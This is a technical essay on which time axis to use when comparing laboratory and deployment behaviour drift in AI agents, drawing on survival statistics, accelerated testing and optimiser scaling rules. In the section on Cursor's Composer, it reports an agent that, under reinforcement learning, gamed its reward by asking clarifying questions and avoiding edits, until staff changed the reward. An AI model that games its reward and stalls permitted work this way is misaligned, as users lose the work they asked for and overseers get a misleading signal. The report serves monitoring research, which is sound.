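# Choosing the time axis for comparing laboratory and deployment drift in AI agents

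## Drift curves and the clocks they can be plotted on

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, feeding it the results of tools such as a file editor or a web browser, until a task ends. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes, summaries or records that are saved from one conversation and given to the model in later ones. After months of use, such an agent may behave differently than it did on its first day. *Drift* is a lasting change in an agent's measured behaviour or values relative to its starting point. A *drift curve* plots that change against a quantity that increases over the agent's lifetime.

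Deployment takes months, and researchers would like to see the same drift in the laboratory within days. To check whether a laboratory run reproduced what happened in deployment, they have to compare the two drift curves on a shared horizontal axis. That axis could measure hours, conversations, or changes to the agent's memory. Any quantity that never decreases during an agent's life can serve as a *clock*, but two curves that coincide on one clock can lie far apart on another.

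### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model turns input into output. In many deployed agents nobody touches the weights between model releases. Behaviour can move all the same, because the text in front of the model changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the change as an update rule:

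M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

A *session* is one bounded period of use. M(t) is the memory that the agent brings to session t, and H(t) is the history of that session, meaning its dialogue. U is the procedure that turns M(t) and H(t) into the next memory. θ stands for the settings of the memory system, which are the model that writes the memory, the prompt it is given, and the word limit.

Suppose the agent reads M(1) on Monday and talks with its user, and U then uses the conversation to update the memory to M(2). On Tuesday the agent has the same weights but reads M(2), so it may answer Monday's question differently. Since U takes its own earlier output as input, a distortion from Monday can carry over into every later version of the memory. θ can also change. If the operator replaces the model that writes the memory, the update rule changes from that session on.

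*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how repeated summarizing can distort a memory. A user mentions liking mildly spicy food. One summary records that the user likes spicy food, a later one that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. The paper is conceptual, so the example illustrates a mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

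In experiments, memory content alone can change an agent's behaviour. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios in which the memory holds a preference, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, that is irrelevant to the task. The rate of degraded parameters in the agent's tool calls was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones, and the effect appeared in all eight models. Because the experiment compares only two states of memory, it gives no curve and doesn't show how long an agent would take to get from one state to the other.

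### Probes and checkpoints

To draw a drift curve, an experimenter must repeat the same measurement many times. A *probe* is a fixed question or task with a scorable answer, and a *checkpoint* is a point in the agent's life when the experimenter gives it the probes. In the simplest scheme, drift at a checkpoint is the score there minus the score at the start.

Measuring an agent's drift can distort it, because an agent with a memory may store the probe or its own answer and carry them into the next session. Zhu and colleagues therefore freeze the memory at each checkpoint, so the agent can read it to answer the probe but cannot add to it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long coding sessions, copies the session state, probes the copy and then discards it.

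In one of those sessions, the researchers put 25 probes to the agent at 12 positions. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept to the manner of a programming assistant, and the researchers compared these scores with those the agent's model got after meaningless filler of equal length. For one model, the gap averaged 0.72 points. It was present at the earliest position and remained after five compactions (*compaction* means replacing a long history or memory with a shorter summary). This change happened within a session, not over months, but its shape matters for choosing a time axis. A curve that jumps at once and then stays level looks much the same on every clock, so only a curve that is still changing can give a reason to choose one clock over another.

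### Why laboratories compress time

*Time compression* means running an agent so that long deployment exposure fits into a short laboratory period. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper on the long-term effects of chatbots on people, give several reasons for simulating long use. Long studies with real users are expensive and hard to organise, and some of the behaviour worth studying could harm the people exposed to it. A simulation also gives the researcher control over the scenario. Finally, a provider may well replace the model before a six-month study ends.

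Compression does not speed everything up equally. *EMIP* (2026) describes a research platform built on the game Minecraft, where researchers can set how fast the game world advances. The time the model needs to compute a reply does not shrink along with it, and neither does the time a human participant needs to answer. So if a model was already busy around the clock, a world that runs ten times as fast leaves it a tenth as many calls per simulated hour. (*Simulated time* is the date and hour that a test environment reports to the agent.)

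Researchers can also fit more history into each laboratory session. One version of Zhu and colleagues' test puts the competing facts from 200 sessions into 50. An agent at session 50 of this version has met as many competing facts as an agent at session 200 of the longer one. The choice of time axis determines whether that agent is plotted at 50 or at 200.

### Five clocks

A *gradient update* is one change that a training algorithm makes to the model's weights. This clock does not advance for an agent whose weights stay fixed.

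A *memory write* is one operation that adds to, edits or deletes from the persistent memory. Lam and colleagues also list retrieval as a memory operation, but it does not count as a write.

A *user turn* is one message from the user, an *agent step* is one model call or tool action, and a session is larger than either. These units are far from interchangeable. The coding session that Ding and colleagues probed ran to 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, or nearly eight steps per turn.

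Language models read and produce text in fragments of words called tokens. The token clock counts every token the model processes while the agent works, including those in long tool outputs that users don't see.

*Wall-clock time* is elapsed real time, in hours or days, whether or not the agent is active. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for long-running agents, reports a deployment that lasted 23 days in wall-clock time, though the agent operated on only 19 of them.

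The table shows one day of an invented agent's activity on all five clocks and counts interactions in both turns and steps. The agent helps run a small office, and its operator trains the weights a little every night on the day's conversations. The token column leaves out the text that the training algorithm processes.

| Part of the day (invented) | Gradient updates | Memory writes | User turns | Agent steps | Tokens | Wall-clock time |
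|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–09:00, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 h |
| 09:00–09:40, session on the week's meetings | 0 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 18,000 | 40 min |
| 09:40–14:00, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 h 20 min |
| 14:00–15:30, session repairing a spreadsheet | 0 | 3 | 8 | 110 | 240,000 | 1 h 30 min |
| 15:30–23:00, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 h 30 min |
| 23:00–23:10, compaction of the memory | 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 22,000 | 10 min |
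| 23:10–23:30, training | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 min |
| 23:30–24:00, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 min |
| Whole day | 40 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 280,000 | 24 h |

The spreadsheet session has fewer user turns and memory writes than the morning session but more than thirteen times as many tokens. Most of the day's memory writes happen at 11 p.m. with no user present, when the compaction deletes nine old notes and adds three summaries. The whole day lasts twenty minutes on the gradient clock.

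### Exchange rates

An *exchange rate* is how many units of one clock pass per unit of another. In the invented day, the agent averages 20 memory writes per day, one write per user turn, and 14,000 tokens processed per write. Individual sessions differ widely from these averages. The morning session runs at 1,500 tokens per user turn and the spreadsheet session at 30,000.

If every exchange rate were constant, and the same in laboratory and deployment, nobody would need to think about the axis. Take a drift curve D(a), where a counts memory writes, and suppose that r tokens pass per write. After b tokens the agent has made b/r writes, so the same curve on the token axis is D(b/r). It is the old curve, stretched sideways by the factor r. With the same r in both settings, both curves stretch equally. If they coincided before, they still do, and a gap at 100 writes turns up unchanged at 100r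 tokens. Switching clocks would be like switching from miles to kilometres. (Strictly, agreement survives even when r varies, as long as any given number of writes goes with the same number of tokens in both settings. Constancy is only needed to keep the shape of the curves.)

A laboratory that compresses time deliberately breaks the condition. Suppose it replays thirty identical days of the invented agent's life in a single day, including every conversation, compaction and training run. The laboratory and deployed agents both end with 600 memory writes, 600 user turns, 8.4 million tokens and 1,200 gradient updates. On any of those clocks, the two curves end at the same point on the time axis, but on the wall clock, the laboratory curve ends at day 1 and the deployment curve at day 30.

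Now suppose the laboratory leaves out the nightly compaction to save money. It still reaches 600 user turns, but only 240 memory writes. The user-turn and memory-write clocks, which previously agreed, now disagree too, and inspecting the curves cannot show which one to trust.

Knowing what causes the drift would settle which clock to use. The right clock is the count that must be equal in the laboratory and in deployment for the cause to have had the same effect in both. If the agent drifts because it keeps rewriting its memory, then 600 writes in a day should produce about as much drift as 600 writes in a month, provided that the pace itself makes no difference, a condition called reciprocity. If it drifts because its stored facts go out of date, 600 writes in a day produce almost none of the drift seen over a month. A causal clock is one on which the drift curve stays the same when an experimenter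 changes the rates of the other clocks.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of mental-health trouble ten times. Within a single conversation this may be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly sessions it may point to something more serious. The two cases have similar token counts but very different elapsed times. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with how a model should respond to the user and do not measure drift in the model, but their example shows how much information a token axis can leave out.

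### What researchers have measured so far

A search of the preprint literature found no study that runs the same agent in a laboratory and in deployment, with matched histories, and compares the two drift curves across these clocks. For now, any answer to the central question must be inferred from how the mechanisms work and from studies that used one of these clocks for other purposes.

Those studies are hard to combine. *Agent Drift* (2026) measures time in interactions. In its projections from 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift set in after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline was faster between interactions 300 and 400 than in the first hundred. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses calendar weeks and models the uncertainty about an agent's score on an index as growing with the square root of elapsed time, from 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks to 0.30 after twelve.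 But most of the unexplained movement in that index occurred in a single step, so the smooth growth reflects the forecasting model more than the agent. Without the number of interactions per week, we can't tell whether drift after 73 interactions comes sooner or later than drift after eight weeks. The two papers also measure different things on the vertical axis.

Even a single framework can use two clocks. Lam and colleagues define drift after T update steps, but their rule for fading old memories uses elapsed time in "conversational turns or absolute hours", and they leave the choice between those units open. A user who goes on holiday for two weeks adds 336 hours but no turns, so under that rule the agent's memories would fade during the holiday only if time is counted in hours.

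*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives language models personas with assigned values and tracks those values over a series of conversations. By its strict measure, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. The paper explicitly does not claim that its conversations match the pace at which human values change in the real world.

Deployment records are even shorter. *Springdrift* covers 23 days of one system, describes its evidence as limited and calls for long-term evaluation. Zhu and colleagues list checking against weeks of data from agents in real use as an open problem. Such data may be hard to get because, according to Mitchell and colleagues, private companies hold the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term records of people using chatbots, and outside researchers cannot study them.

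## What makes a clock follow the cause of drift

With no matched runs to consult, the choice of a clock has to start from a definition of what a good one would be. Let t be the wall-clock time since the agent started, τ(t) the reading of the chosen clock at that moment, and D(t) the drift at that moment. Plotting the drift curve on the chosen clock means writing

D(t) = g(τ(t))

where g is the shape of the curve on that axis. For a single agent with a single history, this is almost always possible. As long as the clock keeps moving while the agent drifts, every reading of the clock goes with one value of drift, and g is simply the list of those pairs. The equation says something about the world only if the same g also holds for other histories.

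For a causal clock, g must stay the same when an experimenter changes the pace of τ or of any other count. If the agent runs once on schedule A and once on schedule B, both runs should show the same drift at the same clock reading, apart from random variation.

The office agent from the previous section makes 20 memory writes a day. If its drift score rises by 0.01 a day, it will have drifted by 0.30 after 30 days and 600 writes. Rates of 0.01 per day and 0.0005 per write both fit these data perfectly, and another year of data at the same write rate wouldn't distinguish them. Now suppose an experimenter halves the number of daily writes and changes nothing else.

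| Schedule (invented) | Drift after 30 days | Drift per day | Drift per write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 writes a day | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 10 writes a day, if writes cause the drift | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 writes a day, if elapsed time causes the drift | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Whichever cause is at work, one of the two slopes survives the change, and that slope belongs to the causal clock.

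Comparing heavily used and lightly used deployed agents is a poor substitute for this intervention. People who use an agent heavily may also ask it for different things. The agent also influences some of the counts. If drift makes it save more notes, the memory-write clock speeds up, and a correlation between drift and memory writes doesn't show which causes the other.

The condition always refers to some range of rates. A clock can work between 10 and 100 writes a day and fail at 10,000. For a comparison, the range must include both the laboratory rate and the deployment rate.

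### Ideal time scales

Reliability statisticians reached the same idea by studying machines whose age can be measured in more than one way. An aircraft's wear, for example, can plausibly be measured by its age in years, its flight hours or its number of landings. Duchesne and Lawless (2000) give this example in *Alternative time scales and failure time models* and ask what makes such a scale "good".

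Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, a thesis that Lawless supervised, has a precise answer. Let T be the time at which a unit fails, and let P be its usage path, meaning the full record of how its hours, landings and other usage measures grew over time. A time scale τ turns elapsed time and the usage path so far into a single number that never decreases. It is an *ideal time scale* if, for every usage path P and every time t,

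Pr(T ≥ t | P) = G(τ(t))

where G is a strictly decreasing function that is the same for all paths. In words, two units with the same age on this scale have the same probability of having survived to that age, however differently their owners used them.

Duchesne illustrates this with an imaginary population in which each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day. The ideal time scale is age in years plus packs smoked divided by 365. A 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is as old on this scale as a 60-year-old who has never smoked.

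That example also has a stronger property, which Duchesne takes from a 1995 paper by the statistician Oakes. Survival is *collapsible* in a set of usage measures y₁, …, yₚ if

Pr(T ≥ t | P) = S(t, y₁(t), …, yₚ(t))

for some function S. The probability depends on the usage path only through the current totals, so the route to those totals makes no difference. One can then combine the totals into a single ideal time scale. Suppose two aircraft are both ten years old, with 20,000 flight hours and 8,000 landings each, but one flew mostly in its early years and the other mostly in its later ones. If survival is collapsible in age, hours and landings, they have the same chance of having survived so far. An ideal time scale in general may use the whole history, while a collapsible model needs only today's meter readings. The clocks in a drift study are meter readings of this kind.

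Drift is a matter of degree, but we can define failure as the event of an agent's drift first exceeding a threshold, such as 0.2. If drift is an increasing function g of the clock τ, every agent crosses the threshold at the same reading of τ, whatever its schedule. If agents also differ at random, they cross at different readings, but the distribution of those readings should not depend on the schedule. A causal clock is therefore also an ideal time scale for crossing any given level of drift, provided that the experimenter sets the schedules.

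This proviso is needed because Duchesne's definition concerns probabilities given a usage path and assumes the path is independent of when the unit fails. Mileage on a car usually meets that assumption, but measured wear does not, and Duchesne leaves such internal measures out of the theory. Memory writes fall in between because the agent makes many of them itself.

Engineers can also learn about causes from an ideal time scale. In one of Duchesne's cases, engineers wanted to know why cracks appeared where an aircraft's wing joins the fuselage. If resonance from engine noise caused the cracks, flight hours should be the ideal scale, and if the stress of landing caused them, the number of landings should be. The two causes called for completely different repairs. In inspection data from 16 aircraft, Kordonsky and Gertsbakh found that flight hours were the better scale, and Duchesne's reanalysis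 gave the same result. But researchers had not assigned the aircraft their schedules, so the result favours resonance but doesn't rule out some other cause that increases with flight hours.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Duchesne proves that an ideal time scale always exists. The proof defines time, for each usage path, as the total risk of failure that a unit has accumulated so far. Units with equal accumulated risk then have equal chances of survival by construction.

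If drift only ever increases, using the drift score itself as the clock makes the laboratory and deployment curves coincide exactly, as the line D = τ. This match is worthless because reading the clock requires measuring the drift. A useful clock must be a quantity that researchers can record without looking at the drift, and they must choose it before seeing whether the curves agree.

Even a reasonable time scale can fit the data well and be wrong. Duchesne reanalysed the lifetimes of 30 steel specimens subjected to six different mixtures of high-stress and low-stress cycles. One scale added the two counts, with each high-stress cycle worth 6.7 low-stress ones. Another raised each count to a power and multiplied the results. On the second scale, specimens with a middling mixture seemed to last longer than those with an extreme one, so the scale wasn't ideal. Yet when Duchesne checked the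 lifetimes against two standard distributions, the plots looked just as straight for this scale as for the better one. The flaw appeared only in a plot of lifetimes against the mixture of stresses. In a drift study, the equivalent mistake would be to trust a smooth curve on the memory-write axis without checking whether agents with different numbers of writes per day lie on the same curve.

Sometimes researchers cannot detect the flaw from the data. Duchesne also examined 40 locomotive motors for which the records gave both days and miles at failure. The motors had all averaged roughly the same number of miles per day, and a straight line through the origin, predicting miles from days, explained 97.6% of the variation in miles. One form of combined scale gave miles alone as the best estimate, another gave days alone, and the confidence intervals covered nearly everything in between. A researcher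 studying a fleet of agents that all make about 20 writes a day would have the same problem, however many agents there were.

### When cycles can replace years

Manufacturers have used accelerated tests for decades because they can't wait twelve years to find out whether a part lasts that long. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes several ways to speed up a test, including heat, humidity and high voltage. *Use-rate acceleration*, in which the tester runs the product more often than its owner would, is the closest to replaying an agent's history.

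Escobar and Meeker give the example of a bearing in a washing machine. At 8 loads a week, its median life is 12 years, or about 5,000 loads. At 112 loads a week, the machine reaches 5,000 loads in roughly 10 months. Measuring the bearing's life in loads instead of years is correct only if running the machine fourteen times as often doesn't change the number of loads to failure. They call this condition *reciprocity*, and replaying a month of memory writes in a day also depends on it.

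Reciprocity fails if the product needs time to recover between uses. If a tester doesn't let a toaster cool between slices, heat builds up and the toaster wears out in fewer cycles than it would in a family's kitchen. A fast test can also underestimate wear. Some copier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, and some products deteriorate while idle, so a fast test misses part of the damage.

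When reciprocity fails, engineers often use an empirical rule in place of the simple ratio:

acceleration factor = (test rate / normal rate)ᵖ

The acceleration factor is normal life divided by life in the test, both measured in elapsed time. With p = 1, reciprocity holds. If p were 0.8 for the washing machine (an invented value), running it fourteen times as often would shorten its life by a factor of only about 8.3, and the bearing would survive about 1.7 times as many loads as at home. With p above 1, as with the overheated toaster, the bearing would survive fewer loads than at home. Testers can estimate p by running the product at two or more rates, but not from a single fast test.

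A test can also be so harsh that it causes a new kind of failure. In one set of insulation tests that Escobar and Meeker discuss, the specimens at the highest voltage failed differently from those at lower voltages, probably because of heat, and the analysts dropped them. Escobar and Meeker also report an engineer's warning that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable, but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Replaying thirty days in one day is a factor of 30. The warning is about hardware, so the figure of 10 doesn't carry over to agents, but the reason for it does. The further a test is from normal use, the more its result depends on an assumption that nobody has checked under those conditions.

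### An agent that gets no time to cool down

Many agents have work to finish after a conversation ends. A background process reads the conversation, selects what to keep and updates the memory. For example, *strands.memory.extraction.coordinator*, a component of the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, collects messages and saves them in the background. Each save to a given memory store waits for the previous one to finish. In ordinary use, these saves have hours to finish, but in a laboratory the next session may begin before they are done.

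This example is an inference from how such software works, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each 2-minute session is followed by a 10-minute background job that makes one memory write, and jobs run one at a time. The deployed agent has one session a day, so every job finishes long before the next session. The laboratory runs the same 30 sessions back to back in one hour.

The first laboratory session ends at minute 2, but its memory update job doesn't finish until minute 12. Sessions 2 to 6 therefore run on the original memory, and session 7 is the first to read an updated one. When session 30 begins at minute 58, only five jobs have finished, whereas the deployed agent's memory has been updated 29 times by the start of its session 30.

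If repeated rewriting of the memory causes the drift, the laboratory agent will have drifted much less than the deployed agent by session 30, because at this pace its memory will have been rewritten fewer than thirty times. A researcher who plots both curves against sessions will wrongly conclude that the laboratory failed to reproduce the drift, when the problem is the use of sessions as the clock.

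Plotting drift against memory writes helps, but it may not fix the comparison. After five writes, the laboratory and deployment memories contain material from the same five sessions, but only the deployed agent had the memory from session 1 when it held session 2. This hardly matters if everything worth remembering comes from a user who follows a fixed script. It matters more if the agent's memory changes its own behavior. For example, if the agent notes after session 1 that its user likes short answers, it then answers more briefly, and the next update records brevity as an established habit. In the laboratory, the agent holds five more sessions before it can read the first note, so this feedback builds up far more slowly. Five writes at laboratory speed are then not equivalent to five writes at deployment speed, and reciprocity fails on the write clock as well.

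Other memory systems would distort the result in other ways. In LangChain's *delayed processing* guide, a program waits before processing a conversation. If new messages arrive during the wait, it cancels the job and schedules a new one that includes them. The code comments suggest a wait of 30 to 60 minutes, though the example uses half a second. With a 30-minute wait and one queue for all sessions, each new laboratory session would cancel the pending job, and a single job would process all thirty sessions at the end. Nowledge's *Background intelligence* page describes similar batching, in which five memories saved in quick succession get one analysis instead of five. Nowledge also limits the number of background tasks per real hour and delays the rest, so compressing a month into a day would allow only a thirtieth as many tasks per simulated day.

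Some designs are less sensitive to pace. Mastra's *observational memory* rewrites its log of observations when it exceeds a set size, by default 40,000 tokens. A faster conversation reaches that size in less time but at the same point in the conversation, so the trigger alone gives no reason to expect pace to make a difference.

When the queue is the problem, a laboratory can pause the agent until the queue clears. Strands Agents provides a function that saves all remaining messages and waits for the saves to finish. Calling it after every session would lengthen the hypothetical experiment from one hour to six, which still compresses the month 120-fold. The pause prevents only breakdowns caused by unfinished memory work, and stored facts still have no time to go out of date.

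### Clocks that are only proxies

Arguably, no clock causes anything itself. A count of landings tracks the force of those landings, which may crack a wing. Similarly, *memory writes* counts operations, but the agent's behaviour changes because a particular write loses or exaggerates a detail. The Leiden dissertation *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales* (2026) says more generally that time scales "serve as proxies for underlying mechanisms". For a cancer patient, time since diagnosis may stand for the accumulated harm of the disease, and age for the body's declining ability to withstand it.

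The objection is correct, but a proxy can still meet the condition, since g only has to stay the same under the changes that separate the laboratory from deployment. If an average write loses as much detail in the laboratory as in deployment, counting writes works as well as counting lost details. But if the laboratory uses short, tidy conversations that are easy to summarise, each write there does less damage, and the proxy fails even though the researcher was right about the mechanism. The name "causal clock" is therefore slightly generous, since it means only that the count tracks the cause over some range of conditions.

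A finer proxy can often replace one that fails. Escobar and Meeker describe how engineers do this for plastics and paints that decay in sunlight. Hours outdoors would be a crude clock, because sunlight varies. The total light that reaches the material is better, but the material doesn't absorb all of it, and some wavelengths do more harm than others. They recommend a clock that in effect counts the absorbed photons that cause chemical change. Even with this clock, reciprocity can fail under very intense light.

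An agent researcher could likewise move from counting all memory writes to counting only those that rewrite old entries, and then to counting the facts that each rewrite alters. But the finer the count, the closer it comes to measuring the drift itself, and a clock that measures drift is worthless because any two curves agree on it. Counting altered facts still avoids this problem, because a researcher can do it by comparing two versions of the memory, without probing the agent's behaviour.

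### When the order of events matters

Drift may depend on the order of events as well as their number, which would be a more damaging problem. Suppose two copies of an agent have recorded the same wrong address for a customer. The user corrects the first copy before the nightly compaction, so its summary contains the right address. The user corrects the second just after the compaction, so its memory holds a summary with the wrong address and a separate note with the right one. By the next morning, both copies have run for the same number of hours and had the same number of sessions, tokens and memory writes, but they may send the next parcel to different addresses.

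Drift of this kind is not collapsible in any of the five clocks, or in any weighted sum of them, because the outcomes differ even though all the totals are equal. An ideal time scale could still exist for the moment when the agent crosses some level of drift, but it would be a formula for processing the agent's entire log, and finding it would be as hard as explaining the drift. Drift can also shrink, for instance when a user corrects the agent, and the drift score then no longer qualifies as a clock because a clock's reading can never decrease.

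Path dependence is easy to miss because, as Duchesne points out, every model is trivially collapsible if usage paths never cross. Suppose the deployed agent always makes 20 writes a day and the laboratory agent always makes 600. After the start, the two settings never share the same combination of writes and days, so the two totals identify both the setting and the moment. One can then write any drift as a function of writes and days, even if it depends entirely on the order of events. To detect path dependence, a researcher needs to compare histories that reach the same totals by different routes.

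In one set of fatigue tests on aluminium, no available count was adequate. The data covered 49 specimens under seven loading programmes, each with a different mix of weak and strong cycles. Duchesne divided the cycles into weaker and stronger ones in two ways and combined the resulting counts in several forms. On every scale he tested, lifetimes still differed between programmes by more than chance would readily explain. He suggests that the counts may have missed something relevant in the loading. This could be the order of the cycles or, equally, differences in strength within each of the two classes.

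Drift in agents with a memory probably depends to some extent on the order of events, since each update takes the previous memory as its input. How much this affects a comparison depends on where the laboratory gets its histories. If it replays the deployed agent's sessions, compactions and corrections in their original order, only differences in pace can separate the two drift curves. A laboratory that generates its own histories can match the total for every type of event and still get the order wrong. Changing the horizontal axis cannot correct that error, even if it makes the curves match.

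## Gradient updates as the axis

When training causes the drift, the number of gradient updates is the natural first choice of time axis. If the agent's memory, prompt and tools stay the same, only an update can change its behaviour, apart from the randomness in any single answer. The drift curve can therefore rise or fall only at an update.

An agent with frozen weights receives no gradient updates, so its whole drift curve falls on a vertical line at zero, with day 1 and day 90 at the same horizontal position. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe today's models as "largely *static* once deployed". Providers replace models from time to time, but they do so on a calendar schedule. Gradient updates are a useful axis for the few agents that keep training on what their users do.

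### A deployed agent that trains on its users

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, continues to train its coding agent Composer after release by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), a March 2026 post on the company's blog, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and, if it passes, releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows at most 144 new versions in thirty days. Tab, Cursor's model that suggests a programmer's next edit, has a shorter interval of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

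The Composer post also reports a case of drift. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and the agent could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It could therefore safely avoid a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, and training pushed it towards asking more and editing less. Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate in their monitoring and changed the reward.

An outside laboratory could not measure this episode in gradient updates, because Jackson and colleagues give the interval between versions but not the number of updates in each one, the learning rate or the batch size. One of their charts plots a training score against successive versions, and another plots the edit rate against time. A month would hold at most 144 updates if each version contained one, and up to 14,400 if each contained a hundred.

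### Why equal step counts can mean unequal training

Even with the count in hand, two runs with the same number of updates may have trained the model by very different amounts. The reason is easiest to see in *stochastic gradient descent*, the simplest common training algorithm. The loss f(x) measures how badly a model with weights x does on its training data, and the gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

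x(k+1) = x(k) − η·g(k)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, so the estimate g(k) equals the true gradient plus an error z(k) with mean zero and covariance Σ/B, which shrinks as the batch grows.

Now add up k updates, and suppose that the weights move so little that ∇f and Σ barely change:

x(k) − x(0) ≈ −kη·∇f − η·[z(0) + … + z(k−1)]

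The first term is the systematic movement, which grows with kη, the *summed learning rate*. The second term is accumulated noise. The errors are independent, so their variances add, giving a total variance of kη²Σ/B. No single count controls both terms because one contains η and the other η².

| Run (invented) | Updates | Learning rate | Batch size | Summed learning rate | Noise variance, relative to run A | Examples processed |
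|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 32 | 0.01 | 1 | 32,000 |
| B | 100 | 0.0001 | 32 | 0.01 | 10 | 3,200 |
| C | 100 | 0.0001 | 320 | 0.01 | 1 | 32,000 |

On an axis of updates, run A is ten times as long as run B. On an axis of summed learning rate, both end at 0.01, but run B has accumulated ten times the noise variance, so its typical random displacement is about 3.2 times as large. Repeated runs on schedule B will scatter more widely, and where the loss surface curves, the noise can also shift their average. Run C uses a batch ten times larger, which removes the extra noise variance.

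Engineers call this adjustment the *linear scaling rule*. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) explain it in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with random jolts in continuous time. In this equation, k updates correspond to a time of kη, and the equation stays the same as long as η/B does. The equation also accounts for changes in the gradient along the path, which the simple sum above leaves out. Its approximation of training improves as the learning rate gets smaller.

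The learning rate often changes during training, and kη then becomes the sum of the rates used at each update. Researchers already use this sum informally. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of a method for preventing harmful side effects of fine-tuning, used a rate that fell steadily from 0.000075 to zero over one pass through the data. For longer runs it used a constant 0.0000375, to keep the "effective update magnitude" of the first pass roughly comparable. Over that pass, the summed rates are equal, but the noise depends on the sum of squared rates, which is a third larger for the falling schedule.

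An update can also advance the count without changing some of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that bfloat16, a number format with few digits, rounds very small changes away. A thousand tiny updates could therefore move some weights less than a hundred larger updates would, even if both sets added up to the same total. In their experiments, though, models trained in a more precise format performed identically to those trained in bfloat16.

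### A different clock for Adam

Language models are usually trained with Adam or a close relative, and these algorithms keep time differently. Adam tracks a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the update by its square root. Malladi and colleagues first work through a simplified case, in which the true gradient is constant and much smaller than the noise. The divisor is then roughly σ, the size of the noise, which is proportional to 1/√B. After k updates:

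systematic movement ≈ (kη/σ)·∇f

noise variance ≈ kη²

The second line does not include batch size, because dividing by σ makes every noisy update about the same size. The repair that worked for run B therefore fails with Adam. A batch ten times larger leaves the noise variance ten times too high and multiplies the systematic movement by about 3.2.

With Adam, keeping both quantities fixed means increasing η with the square root of the batch size and reducing k in proportion to 1/η². Malladi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, k updates of Adam correspond to a time of kη², compared with kη for stochastic gradient descent. An Adam run that matches run A in 100 updates therefore needs a batch of 320 and a learning rate of about 0.0000316, not 0.0001.

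Readings of either clock are comparable only between runs with equal η/B for stochastic gradient descent, or equal η/√B for Adam. Runs matched this way have processed the same number of training examples at the same reading. So when a laboratory changes the batch size to save time, the number of examples is a better axis than the number of updates, as long as the laboratory also adjusts the learning rate to keep the ratio for its optimiser constant.

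The adjustment also changes β₁, the Adam setting that controls how long past gradients influence the current update. When the batch grows by a factor κ, the rule replaces β₁ with 1 − κ(1 − β₁). With the common value of 0.9, a tenfold increase in batch size brings β₁ down to zero, and a larger increase would require a negative value. The theory also applies only when noise dominates the gradient. The rule worked fairly well in the experiments of Malladi and colleagues. On their larger vision tasks, the test accuracy of models trained with small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

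Later work partly supports the result. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of possible scaling rules for Adam, one of which agrees with the square-root rule. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a rule derived only from the differential equation can mislead, because it may preserve the equation but change the initial condition.

Fine-tuning experiments give another reason for caution about comparing summed learning rates. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned nine language models on four customer datasets, using an optimizer related to Adam. Doubling the batch size raised the best learning rate by about 17% in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in Llama models, whereas the square-root rule would raise it by 41%. This doesn't refute the rule, because the best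 rate for one pass through the data isn't necessarily the rate that keeps a run on the same path when the batch size changes. They also compared full fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times higher than for full fine-tuning. A summed learning rate of 0.01 for a deployed agent with fully trained weights is therefore not equivalent to 0.01 for a laboratory copy that uses LoRA to save memory.

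### The same updates on different data

None of these formulas includes which examples the model trains on, though that can matter a lot. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems for exactly 51,200 updates, with one example per update. One run went through 51,200 different examples once, and another went through 1,600 examples 32 times. Both used the same learning-rate schedule, so the runs match in updates, summed learning rate and examples processed. The first averaged 17% on three reasoning benchmarks and the second 39%. Models trained on a single pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

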